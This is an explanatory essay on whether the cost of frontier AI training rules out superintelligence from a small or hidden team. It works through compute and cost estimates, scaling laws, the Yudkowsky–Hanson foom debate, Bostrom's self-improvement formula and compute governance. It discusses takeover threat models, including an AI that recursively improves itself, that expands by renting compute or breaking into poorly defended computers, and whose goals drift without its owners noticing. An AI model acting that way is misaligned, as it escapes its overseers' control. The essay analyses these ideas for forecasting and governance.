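# Does the cost of frontier AI training rule out superintelligence from a small or hidden project?

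## What frontier training costs, and what counts as a small or hidden project

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Early writers on the subject expected that a small team with the right idea could do it on modest hardware, by writing a program that improved itself. Since 2020, however, the most capable systems have come from companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing to train a single model. If the best AI requires a billion-dollar training run, whether a small or secret team could still reach superintelligence first depends largely on what that money pays for.

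### Training, and why more computing helps

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text (short words or pieces of words) through the network, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work, which also uses computing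 power but doesn't change the parameters.

The unit for all of this is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which Our World in Data explains as a single arithmetic calculation such as an addition. For pretraining there is a handy approximation of the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because computing the network's output takes about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition), and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Many newer models use only part of the network for each token, and for those *N* is the number of parameters used per token.

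Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula well, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting parameters. The amount of computing it uses is also no longer negligible. In its overview *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), the AI safety group Redwood Research guesses that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model took about as much chip time as all of GPT-4's pretraining.

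Developers pay for a larger *C* because of scaling laws. These are equations, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training compute-optimal large language models*, fitted this one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, the average penalty for assigning too little probability to the token that really came next, so lower is better. *E* is a floor: some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can do anything about it. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but slowly, since α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. With those exponents, halving the second term takes nearly 8 times the parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times the data. Halving the avoidable part of the loss therefore takes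 roughly 90 times the compute. (The fit comes from runs far smaller than today's, so the 90 is a guide to the shape of the curve more than a forecast.)

All five constants are specific to one training method and one kind of data. A better method has different constants, and a small team that hoped to beat a large one would need to find a much better method.

Loss is also not the same as intelligence. In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models under the name log-perplexity and proposed them as a shared yardstick. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) and to models that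 reason at length before they answer. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics once one reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers on superintelligence, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which log-perplexity.

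Cost estimates are limited in what they can prove because nobody can put even a rough price on superintelligence. Researchers can roughly estimate what today's best models cost to train, but superintelligence might need far more computing than the largest training run so far or, with a better method, less.

### The record from GPT-3 to Grok 4

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware. Developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, rarely publish the numbers themselves. The main points in the series are these, with GPT models from OpenAI and Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI:

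| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | $4 million of hardware use, over the whole development |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million of hardware use and energy, final run only |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million, final run only |

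The compute figures from GPT-4 onwards and the cost for Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. The costs for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4 and about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. Costs have grown more slowly because each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their time and found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016. Extrapolating from GPT-4, they projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. The same trend gives about $300 million for mid-2025, so Grok 4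 cost somewhat more than the trend predicts.

These numbers are probably accurate to within a factor of about two, and less accurate for some models. Where a developer discloses the parameters and the data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the approximation above gives a solid answer. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from estimates of the hardware and the length of the run, and it labels the result low-precision. For several models whose developers don't disclose the parameters, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried that method on models with known compute, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, "speculative". The Grok numbers are based on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

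Training compute also hasn't risen steadily for every developer. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the last, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have taken around 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took less than GPT-4.5. Redwood Research noted in May 2025 that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute, and expected compute to grow about 3.5 times a year from then on, partly because training runs couldn't keep getting longer. So a developer can be at the frontier without having done the largest run. This is only mildly good news for smaller developers, because OpenAI was already one of the industry's largest spenders when it made GPT-5.

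A search of public sources found no documented estimate of training compute or run cost for any closed frontier model released in 2026, only informal guesses based on the power supply of data centres. As of 18 November 2026, none of the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, includes one either. A copy of Epoch AI's summary from September still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

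Other evidence suggests that training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, Grok 3 having been the first. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, a run would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Company spending also suggests growth. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Nobody outside the company can say how much went into any one model.

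### The price of a run and the price of the machines

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost about $40 million, a twentieth as much. The run cost less because OpenAI still had the machines when it ended, with most of their value left. The $40 million covers electricity and the value the machines lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value each year as better ones come out.

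One can also multiply the hours of chip time by what a cloud company charges. That gives about twice as much on average, since the large developers own their machines or negotiate private rates. The low figure that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous is a rental price for the training run alone. None of these methods covers salaries, which with equity came to between 29 and 49 per cent of total development cost for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined. They also leave out the experiments that precede the final run, which take up most of the research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu (2026) studied in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

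Denain and Wu also give the conversion from FLOP to chip time:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

Take a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the period. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they manage 40 per cent of it:

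$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{8}$$

That is about 350 million chip-hours, or $0.7 billion at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00, which gives a cost of about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Utilisation matters just as much, since the cost doubles if it falls to 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less fully because it consists largely of inference, and Denain and Wu assume considerably lower utilisation for it than for pretraining.

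Epoch AI estimates fewer hours for Grok 4 itself, 246 million, which puts the cost at $490 million. If both that number of hours and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are right, the chips ran at about 57 per cent of the peak speed used above. That seems high compared with the 40 per cent that Berg and Ho (2025) assume in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* xAI disclosed so little that either the hours or the FLOP could easily be off, but the difference between $0.5 billion and $0.7 billion hardly matters here.

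Buying the machines would cost about ten times as much. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 H100s at once. The price-performance figure that Berg and Ho use implies about $45,000 per chip, or about $6.5 billion in total. The data centre that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, suggests a similar price. Epoch AI puts its cost at $35 billion for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e).

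A rich hobbyist working from a garage could own a server with eight H100s, which costs around $360,000 at these prices. It would need about 5,000 years to do the run, though it could complete GPT-3's training in about three years.

### Small, hidden, or both

Being small and being hidden are separate properties of a project, and the cost of training affects each differently. People tend to discuss them together because the classic picture is of a few people working unnoticed.

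A small project here means one with tens of people and up to about $10 million of rented computing, which is within a start-up's reach. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 million rents 5 million H100-hours, or about 2,000 chips for 100 days. Those chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the conversion above. That is a third of the computation used to train GPT-4 and about a seventieth of that used to train Grok 4. This assumes that the team spends its whole budget on one training run and that the run succeeds the first time.

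The $10 million line is arbitrary, and many developers fall between it and the frontier. MiniMax, a Chinese company that went public in January 2026, spent $141 million on research computing in a year. That is far less than OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, but MiniMax still counts as large here. Frontier projects became large by this definition only recently. The GPT-3 paper listed 25 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the model's development used up about $4 million of hardware. By this definition GPT-3 was a small project, or very nearly one, though it used machines that a small team could not have bought. GPT-4, less than three years later, had 284 contributors and used up $90 million of hardware.

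A project is hidden if rivals and governments don't know that it exists or don't know its latest results. It is common for only the results to be hidden. Everyone knows that OpenAI exists and roughly how much it spends, but outsiders learned how far its pretraining had come only when it chose to publish a graph that included an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. A well-known company can therefore be months ahead of where anyone else believes it is.

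| | Known to rivals and governments | Unknown to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** (tens of people, under about $10 million of computing) | Small and open: a university group or a start-up that publishes its work | Small and hidden: a self-funded team that tells no one, the classic garage project |
| **Large** (anything well above that) | Large and open: xAI training Grok 4, or a national programme that a government has announced | Large and hidden: a secret state programme, or a well-known company with an unannounced model far beyond its public ones |

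High training costs count directly against the top row. If superintelligence requires a training run at least as large as Grok 4's, and no one finds a far cheaper method, then neither kind of small project can build it from scratch. The same costs would not stop a rich government. Berg and Ho calculated that if the United States pooled private computing and spent at the rate of the Apollo programme, it could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s and carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They left open how secret such a project would be, which doesn't affect their calculation.

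How easily a project can be hidden depends more on its physical size than on its cost. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Spread over 100 days, that is a constant draw of about 130 megawatts, from a site that had to run its own gas turbines. On the same assumptions about power per chip, the $10 million project would draw less than 3 megawatts and could run inside a commercial data centre among many other customers.

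## The case for the small team: seed AI

The argument for a small project grew out of an older one about machines that design machines, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument only concerns what happens after the first such machine exists, so it applies equally to one built by a government laboratory or by a small team.

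The case for the small team comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term seed AI for a program, modest at first, that can redesign itself and so grow more capable without further human work. He developed the idea from about 2001 in essays such as *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The programmers would only need to build a program good enough at AI research to take over the job from them, even if it was less clever than they were. Yudkowsky meant to try this. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his predictions, his employer, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), was still asking on its website in 2006 for money to build a self-improving AI.

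In 2008 he defended the idea in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to improve through the combined work of a whole economy. They used "foom" for the event in dispute, in which one AI rises far above everything else within weeks or hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and the transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street on 29 June 2011.

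That transcript contains the phrase people now associate with the small-team view, "a brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky told the audience that he had stolen it from someone he didn't name. He pictured a programming team, much like those of the time, that finds some new deep insights, combines them with published ones, and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. When an audience member asked whether the team would release anything before then, Yudkowsky joked that they weren't planning to have any windows in the basement, which makes the project hidden as well as small.

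### Why a basement might be enough

Yudkowsky's case has several steps, and the cost of computing bears on some of them much more than on others.

He first claimed that intelligence rests on a few deep ideas. At Jane Street he guessed that researchers needed "about ten more insights", each roughly the size of Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. He got the number by comparing what cognitive science textbooks already explained with what they left open, and admitted that it was intuition. His evidence that the number was small came from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk in his view, with some 30,000 genes for the whole body. Only about five million years of evolution separate humans from chimpanzees, too little time for much new machinery to evolve. Whatever lets people do science therefore has to fit into a fairly short description.

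That seems right, but something with a short description can still be expensive to run. The program that trains a modern language model is short compared with most commercial software, yet a run like Grok 4's cost about half a billion dollars. Even if Yudkowsky is correct that the method for producing intelligence is simple, a small team might not be able to afford to run it.

So a lot depends on his next claim, that the hardware was already sufficient. In a December 2008 comment, he suspected that a mind about as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. He reasoned that the brain is slow. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the brain can do only about a hundred steps in sequence in that time, while a processor could do two billion. He thought the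 brain's enormous number of neurons served mostly to compensate for this slowness, and that a good enough programmer wouldn't need to copy that workaround on a much faster computer.

Language models have turned out very differently. A 2008 desktop with unlimited memory that could do 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second would need about 7 seconds to produce one token from GPT-3, and about 190,000 years to repeat GPT-3's training. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about the best possible method and not the one OpenAI used, but it does mean that nobody has come close to demonstrating such a method.

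The next step is for the AI to redesign itself. People have invented farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use those inventions to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its inventions to change the intelligence that produced them. Yudkowsky compared this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, so that total income compounds instead of growing in a straight line. He expected the sharpest jump when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

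Whether the gains compound depends on how much each one helps with the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

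For an AI, *k* would be the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to 0.5 more, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10. If *k* is above 1, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. Yudkowsky laid out three scenarios: a fizzle, in which each further gain takes exponentially more effort; a steady speed-up across the whole economy, which he attributed to Hanson; and an explosion inside one machine. He favoured the explosion mainly because human evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each advance in intelligence. But applying evidence from brains that evolved over millions of years to software that edits itself is a large extrapolation. Yudkowsky presented the size of *k* as an open problem.

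Finally, rivals would have no time to react. Yudkowsky thought that an AI stuck on a small cluster could rent more computers or break into poorly defended ones. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, he argued, that would still be quite a speed-up, and later improvements would run on all the new hardware. He also expected the improvements to stay with the project that made them, because the AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that one could hardly use another's code.

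The basement team needs only enough hardware for the seed, because the AI is supposed to acquire the rest of what a superintelligence needs by itself. A billion-dollar computing requirement therefore rules out the plan only if it applies before the AI can earn or steal computing power. Whether it does depends on how capable a cheap seed can be.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most careful form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

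$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. As the AI improves, it adds its own effort to that of its makers. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the AI starts to contribute more than its makers do.

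There is no agreed unit of intelligence, but made-up numbers show how the formula behaves. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, on a scale where at *I* = 1 it contributes as much to its own improvement as its human team does. The humans supply one unit of effort throughout, so the total effort is 1 + *I*. Choose the starting recalcitrance so that the humans alone would need two years to get from 0 to 1:

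$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{1+I}{R}, \qquad R = 2 \text{ at the start}$$

| Recalcitrance *R* | Years to reach *I* = 1 | Further years to reach *I* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with total effort: 2(1 + *I*) | 2.0 | 198 |
| Stays constant: 2 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Falls as total effort rises: 2/(1 + *I*) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The AI helps with its own improvement in all three rows. In the top row, the help makes no net difference because the work gets harder exactly as fast as the AI gets better. In the bottom row, the equation reaches infinity after two years, so the assumption behind it must fail before then. The outcome depends almost entirely on *R*, and the formula doesn't determine its value.

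Training costs enter the formula through recalcitrance. If each gain takes a training run several times larger than the last, and requires new chips and power plants, *R* rises steeply. Bostrom thought that *R* might instead be low around human level, partly because of what he called hardware overhang. If software is the last missing piece, the world will already have enough computers to run it very fast or in many copies. An AI could also quickly read what people have already written.

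He was less definite than Yudkowsky about the size of the leading project. He thought that copying a human brain into a computer would take a large programme with a lot of equipment, but he left the matter open for AI and didn't exclude even a lone hacker. A big project would be favoured if the design needed a large store of hand-made knowledge and many parts tuned to one another. A small team could succeed if the design depended on getting a few basic principles right, especially if most of the earlier research was public. He also thought that if the rise to superintelligence took only hours or days, the leading project would probably complete it before any other project had begun its own.

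### How the expectations turned out

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has tested the central claim. But the view also gave people reasons to expect certain things of the years before one, and many of those have now either happened or not:

- **Algorithms would matter much more than computing power.** *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was quite wrong here, on what may have been the central trend of a dozen years of AI. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 when researchers ran a fairly old kind of neural network on graphics chips, which let them make it far larger. From then until 2020 the computing behind the biggest training runs doubled about every six months, and nearly every advance relied on that.
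- **Improvements would stay with the project that made them.** The review counts this as another miss. Most of the field settled on one network design, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech and images as well as text. (The review's case rests on open publication, though, and the frontier companies now keep many of their best methods to themselves.)
- **An AI able to do one human job well would be able to learn many others.** Yudkowsky expected general systems rather than a population of specialists trading skills. This looks good for him, since the same language model now writes software, translates and answers legal questions.
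- **Typing in knowledge by hand wouldn't work, and AI would arrive before anyone could copy a brain into a computer.** He was right about the first. The second looks right too: AI has raced ahead while brain copying is about as distant as it was in 2008.

The review concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but acknowledges that other readers might weigh the topics differently. The topics that matter most for the cost of training are algorithms and sharing, and Yudkowsky did badly on both.

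In December 2008 he also listed some things that shouldn't happen if he was right. One was that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to human level and then somewhat beyond it, without the AI ever gaining insight into its own workings or taking off. He allowed that they might reach average human ability that way, perhaps with huge amounts of hardware, but said this would count somewhat against him. Progress since GPT-3 has looked a lot like that, with companies improving their models by spending more on them and people doing most of the improving.

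That may be changing. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, though people were still needed and code review had become a bottleneck. If this is the beginning of Good's loop, it has begun inside a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. A small team's seed AI would have to overtake systems that are already helping to improve themselves on far more hardware.

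Steven Byrnes, who still defends a version of the older view in *Foom & Doom 1*, writes that most AI safety researchers now put it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". But the claim that a small team could build superintelligence hasn't been falsified. The argument was about a kind of program that nobody has written, and the success of a different kind doesn't show that it can't exist. The record does remove most of the reason to expect such a program soon. In 2008 one could believe that large computers had achieved little in AI because computing power wasn't the obstacle, but that explanation no longer fits.

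### What Yudkowsky now maintains

Yudkowsky had allowed for larger projects well before language models. He wrote in 2013 that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, although he still expected AI to be mostly about algorithms. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said the work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement".

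In a March 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected scaling to produce. But he also claims that events have supported his side of the debate more than Hanson's. His favourite example in 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. It had a simpler design than its predecessors and learned without human games. This is good evidence that a simple method can quickly surpass human ability, but poor evidence that a small team could do this in a basement, because AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than any other system in a 2018 OpenAI survey.

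Eliezer Yudkowsky still argues that a better method can drastically cut the amount of computing AI needs. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for a legal ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and wanted governments to lower it as training methods became more efficient.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, takes this much further. In the book's illustrative story, the dangerous AI comes from a large company and runs on 200,000 chips, so he and Soares evidently no longer assume that a small project will get there first. They worry about what a small cluster could do later, once better algorithms exist. They propose international monitoring of all large collections of AI chips, and would make it illegal to own more than a very small number without monitoring. Their example of a limit is eight of the most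 advanced chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI techniques.

They propose such a low limit because nobody can calculate how many chips would be dangerous. If governments set the limit too low, some researchers and businesses have to work under supervision, but they believe everyone will die if it is set too high. They don't claim that eight chips are dangerous now. Eight H100s would need about 5,000 years for a training run like Grok 4's, so someone would have to find a method about 5,000 times more efficient to do it in one year.

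Whether the limit seems sensible therefore depends on how likely one thinks an improvement of that size is, and how much warning there would be. A government that could see efficiency rising severalfold each year could start with a much higher limit and lower it on a schedule, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. A limit of eight chips makes more sense if a few new ideas might quickly deliver most of the improvement, which fits his guess at Jane Street that only about ten insights were missing. Enforcing that limit would be much harder than watching large data centres, since an eight-chip server fits in a cupboard and draws about 10 kilowatts.

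## The case that superintelligence needs a large project

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, held that capability builds up from thousands of modest improvements that many people make and trade. A team that works alone has to do without most of them, so he didn't think a handful of insights could carry it past everyone else. Other writers reach a similar conclusion from computing power. They observe that the most successful AI methods use the most computing power, and infer that whoever has the most chips will build superintelligence first. People tend to conflate the two arguments, although Hanson's counts almost as heavily against a single billion-dollar company as against a small team in a basement.

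### Thousands of small improvements

Hanson argued, in posts that he and Yudkowsky reprint, that if a small team could ever improve its own tools until it far outpaced the rest of the world, the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team should have done it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also depend on countless small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was too weak because better tools didn't give Engelbart's team better brains.

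Hanson separated an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller parts and knowledge that fill it. If an AI's abilities come mostly from content and developers share it, the whole industry may improve very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead through architecture, a project would have to find many powerful insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough to overtake the rest of the world.

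Hanson's record on this is mixed. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Pretraining consists largely of feeding raw text into a fairly simple network, and it has gone much further than he expected. He also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which language models have since far surpassed. But in the same exchange he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows, which is a good description of what pretraining does. For this reason, a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson about human content. It sides with Yudkowsky about sharing, since developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse very little.

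When Hanson revisited the question in *Foom Update* (2022), he accepted that architecture substantially affects how well the new systems perform. He also noted that the best of them weren't much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future in which one system is far better than the others.

### Computing power as the main ingredient

The best-known statement of the computing argument is Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually beats it. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who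 had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game. Sutton names search and learning as two techniques that keep improving as computation grows.

In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton credits the success of general methods to the falling price of computation, which helps everyone, although people cite the essay for the view that the biggest spender wins. Deep Blue needed special hardware to beat Kasparov in 1997, and a free chess app on a phone now plays better. The methods that win are also simple and general, much as believers in seed AI expected. On Sutton's account, a small team with a good general method might only have to wait until it could afford to run it.

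The writers on compute governance, the use of control over chips to control AI, make the stronger claim about who can build what. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call computing hardware the key factor in who has been able to build leading language models. They recommend it to governments because it is:

- **detectable**, since large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry buildings;
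- **excludable**, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm;
- **quantifiable**, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.

Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. All of this is useful only if dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. They acknowledge that some specialised systems have done impressive things with much less computing than frontier models, and that small-scale uses that pose major risks would need another kind of control.

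In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. The next month Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Both were raising enormous sums to buy chips at the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Forecasters also build the need for large amounts of computing power into their scenarios. In one scenario from 2026, a secret project with the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips progresses slowly in a world with the equivalent of about 200 million, mainly because it has so little computing power.

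Altman's rule also puts small projects at less of a disadvantage than it seems to, because on a logarithmic scale every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The $10 million project has about a seventieth of Grok 4's training compute, and GPT-3 had about a seventieth of GPT-4's. If the rule is right and everyone uses the same methods, a small team today is about as far behind Grok 4 as GPT-3 was behind GPT-4, which is still a large gap.

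### Who got there first

If capability follows computing power, the largest training runs should have produced the important firsts. The table lists some of the main firsts since 2020, based mostly on their developers' announcements.

| Date | Capability | Developer and system | Size of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | New language tasks from a few examples | OpenAI, GPT-3 | Largest for a language model at the time |
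| November 2020 | Protein structures at close to laboratory accuracy | DeepMind, AlphaFold 2 | About a hundredth of GPT-3's |
| July 2021 | Working programs from a written description | OpenAI, Codex | Smaller than GPT-3's |
| April 2022 | Detailed images from almost any description | OpenAI, DALL·E 2 | Undisclosed |
| March 2023 | High marks in professional exams, including the bar exam | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Largest known at the time |
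| September 2024 | Long reasoning before an answer | OpenAI, o1 | Undisclosed |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Undisclosed |
| 2026 | Groundbreaking mathematics, by OpenAI's own account | OpenAI | Undisclosed |

Two developers account for all eight, and neither is small. Choosing different capabilities would change the list somewhat, but it would be hard to find any as general as a language model where a team of tens of people with $10 million came first.

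The table gives much less support to the claim that the largest *run* comes first. That is known to be true for only two of the eight, GPT-3 and GPT-4. AlphaFold 2 and Codex are clear exceptions, and nobody outside the companies can tell for the other four. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. A start-up could have rented those, but it would have lacked DeepMind's team and the years that team had spent on the problem. So the record mostly shows that rich organisations get there first, and the final training run is only one of the things they spend money on.

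GPT-3 also complicates this case because it cost little enough to count as small, so by that measure a small project did lead the world in 2020. It led because nobody else had yet spent as much on a language model. Today $10 million rents over 20 times GPT-3's compute, but that is no longer enough to lead. Sastry and colleagues report that even the first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had plenty of compute themselves or had large grants from organisations that did.

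### If a rich laboratory learns of the idea

Suppose that a small team does find a much better method, one that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor *g*. The team overtakes a richer laboratory only if

$$g > \frac{C_{\text{large}}}{C_{\text{small}}}$$

where the two *C*s are the training compute that each can afford. For the $10 million project against a run like Grok 4's, *g* has to be more than about 70. If the laboratory then learns the method, and it works as well in large runs as in small ones, the laboratory gets the same factor and is 70 times ahead again.

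The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent but far more to scale up. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 trained their larger version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that inventing it took no more data or compute than researchers already had. Three years later, OpenAI used about 13,000 times as much compute to train GPT-3 on the same basic design. The argument assumes that a rich laboratory will recognise a good idea when it sees one, but Google was slow to do so even with its own. It had far more money than OpenAI, yet OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google built a comparable model.

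The laboratory also has to hear about the idea. Hanson considers long secrecy unlikely. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he writes that technologies rarely advance in one big jump, rarely improve abilities broadly, and, if powerful, rarely stay secret inside one project, and that the combination is rarer still. He gives the whole runaway scenario a probability of much less than one per cent. That scenario also includes an AI whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, so his probability for a secret breakthrough alone should be higher. A secret team that sells nothing also earns nothing to buy chips with. But this argument doesn't apply to a small team until its secret gets out, and a team that publishes may learn little from its rivals in return.

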